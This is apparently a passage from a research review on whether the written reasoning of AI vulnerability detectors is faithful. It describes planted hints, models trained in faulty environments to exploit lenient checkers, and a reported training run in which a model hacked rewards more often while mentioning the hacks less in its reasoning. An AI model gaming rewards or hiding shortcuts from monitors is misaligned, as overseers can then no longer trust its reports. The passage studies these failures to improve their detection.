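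These results are less alarming than they first seem for training methods that use a judge's decisions as the reward, because most of the jury's errors involve the middle label. Rewarding only the analyses that the jury labelled "correct" would have rewarded 68, of which 58 deserved it. It would also have left 44 of the 102 sound analyses unrewarded, losing much of the training signal. The researchers deliberately chose a test set with many cases that a monitor had got wrong, so both error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary answers.

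Li, Ma and colleagues conclude instead that a judge's failure doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful. Two humans given the same material agreed moderately well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either was only about 0.15. The material evidently contained information that the jury failed to use.

The researchers also planted hints, but in general-knowledge and science questions rather than code. When the prompt stated that an expert endorsed a wrong option, DeepSeek-14B chose that option in 112 of 398 questions. In a smaller selection of cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. A mention doesn't prove that the trace describes the expert's influence correctly, and seven attempts to locate that influence inside the model failed. The researchers note that they did not alter or shorten the traces to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning,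 and they did not run that test in their vulnerability study either.

### Confidence that comes too early

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, developed the cut-off test into a detector of shortcuts. After each step of a trace, their method ends the reasoning and forces the model to begin its answer. It then records the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token $i$ and calculates

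$$\text{confidence} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Confidence is measured as the negative of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads over more tokens. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The area under the confidence curve over the whole trace is larger for models whose confidence rises early.

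Applied to the Intel trace, with invented probabilities and "vulnerable" and "safe" as the only possible answers, the calculation would look like this:

| Trace cut after | Gradual: P(vulnerable) | Confidence | Early: P(vulnerable) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50% | −0.69 | 95% | −0.20 |
| Step 2 | 60% | −0.67 | 95% | −0.20 |
| Step 3 | 95% | −0.20 | 95% | −0.20 |
| Average | | −0.52 | | −0.20 |

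Both models end up 95% sure, and they could have written identical traces. Only the averages separate them.

To produce verifiable shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues created three situations for models with three or four billion parameters. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In the other two, they trained the models with GRPO in a faulty environment until the models earned more reward than ones trained in a sound environment. In one faulty environment, the data contained a hidden hint, such as numbering each maths question with its own answer. In the other, the checker accepted any number divisible by 5 in maths, and any answer containing a "2" in the code tasks. The researchers counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed only while the hint or fault was present.

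The table shows how often the method would rank a random shortcut trace above a random faithful one. Each range covers three models, and guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the shortcut | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | 78–83% | 64–71% |
| Hidden hint | 86–94% | 69–77% |
| Faulty checker | 90–95% | 70–77% |

The results are strong for maths and modest for code. Zhang and colleagues think their method does worse on code because the answers are longer, so the first token reveals less about the whole. GPT-4o, which looked for shortcuts by reading the traces, did worse in every setting. Its F1 on code ranged from 22% to 63%, compared with 63% to 80% for their method. (If half of the traces were shortcuts, flagging all of them would score 67%.) Asking the models how confident they were didn't work either, because they usually reported lower confidence when they had taken a shortcut.

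The code tasks come from CRUXEval, which tests whether a model understands what a program does when it runs. None of them involves finding vulnerabilities. But the hidden hints resemble the leaks in vulnerability datasets, such as the functions named `bad()` in the Juliet suite, and a one-word verdict would avoid the problem of long answers. The method might therefore transfer to vulnerability detection, but there are two obstacles.

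One problem is that many detectors lean towards a single verdict. Some of the models in TrapEval flagged more than 90% of all code, so they would probably be confident from the first step whether or not a trace contained real analysis, and the method would flag nearly all their traces. The other problem is that Zhang and colleagues set their threshold using examples of known shortcuts. Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in real vulnerability data, and early confidence might mean only that the flaw was obvious. Training a detector on Juliet with the telltale names left in, then removing them to see which verdicts change, would provide known examples of shortcuts and a fair first test of the method.

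### Does grading a trace improve the analysis or the wording?

Several detectors in earlier sections were trained on a judge's assessments of their explanations. Critics worry that this training changes the wording of the explanations but not the process that produces the answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case that looks like this. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

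If the model began with 100 hacks and the 26% rise refers to the number of hacks, it would finish with 126. The number it left unmentioned would rise from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to about 80. On this estimate, most of the increase in unmentioned hacks came from the model hacking more often. It still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, though apparently in fewer or milder words.

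Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change in wording. However, the run was small and not part of any production model.

A grader that only reads the text also can't be expected to favour faithful traces. Zhang and colleagues gave two reward models (models that score answers) responses of which half were correct and half were faithful. The responses the models accepted were correct more often than faithful, by 9.4 percentage points in maths and 7.15 in code. Their conclusion that reward models favour plausible shortcuts seems too strong, because a perfect judge of correctness would accept only correct responses, about half of them faithful, and so would show a gap of 50 points. The result does confirm that selecting for correct answers isn't the same as selecting for faithful reasoning.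 Attaching a warning to the suspected shortcuts made the accepted responses more faithful.

A good defence of detectors trained with a root-cause reward is that rewarding a true statement differs from penalising an admission. In Google's run, which penalised admissions, the model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less often. To earn a root-cause reward, a detector has to name the missing check on `pdata->name`. That requires information about the flaw, which it can't get by leaving something out or wording its trace better. The judge also deducts nothing if the trace admits to a guess.

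This reply addresses the worry about concealment better than the worry about faithfulness. A detector that labels the old Intel driver "vulnerable" as soon as it sees the name `devm_kasprintf` could still earn full reward for a true explanation that played no part in the verdict. Patched examples penalize this shortcut, but only until the model also learns to look for a visible check. The reply is also weaker when the reward scores the explanation's quality, as VULPO's checklists do, because better wording can raise that score.

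Nobody seems to have tested whether a vulnerability detector's written reasoning produces its verdict. The studies of OpenVul, VULPO and DAGVUL measure whether the explanation is right, and the models that Li, Ma and colleagues probed had no special training for the task. Lu and colleagues describe DAGVUL as enforcing "causal dependencies between reasoning steps", but these dependencies are citations within the written reasoning, and the verdict might not depend on them.

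DAGVUL's format would make the test unusually easy, because every conclusion lists the steps it relies on. In the earlier example of a 16-byte buffer, step 5 infers that `n` is at most 16, and step 9 confirms an out-of-bounds write when `n` is exactly 16. A researcher could change step 5 to "at most 15" and have the model write the rest of the graph. If the model neither corrects the altered step nor drops the out-of-bounds write, its conclusion doesn't depend on the step it cites. Running the same test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the reward made the verdict depend more or less on the written analysis.
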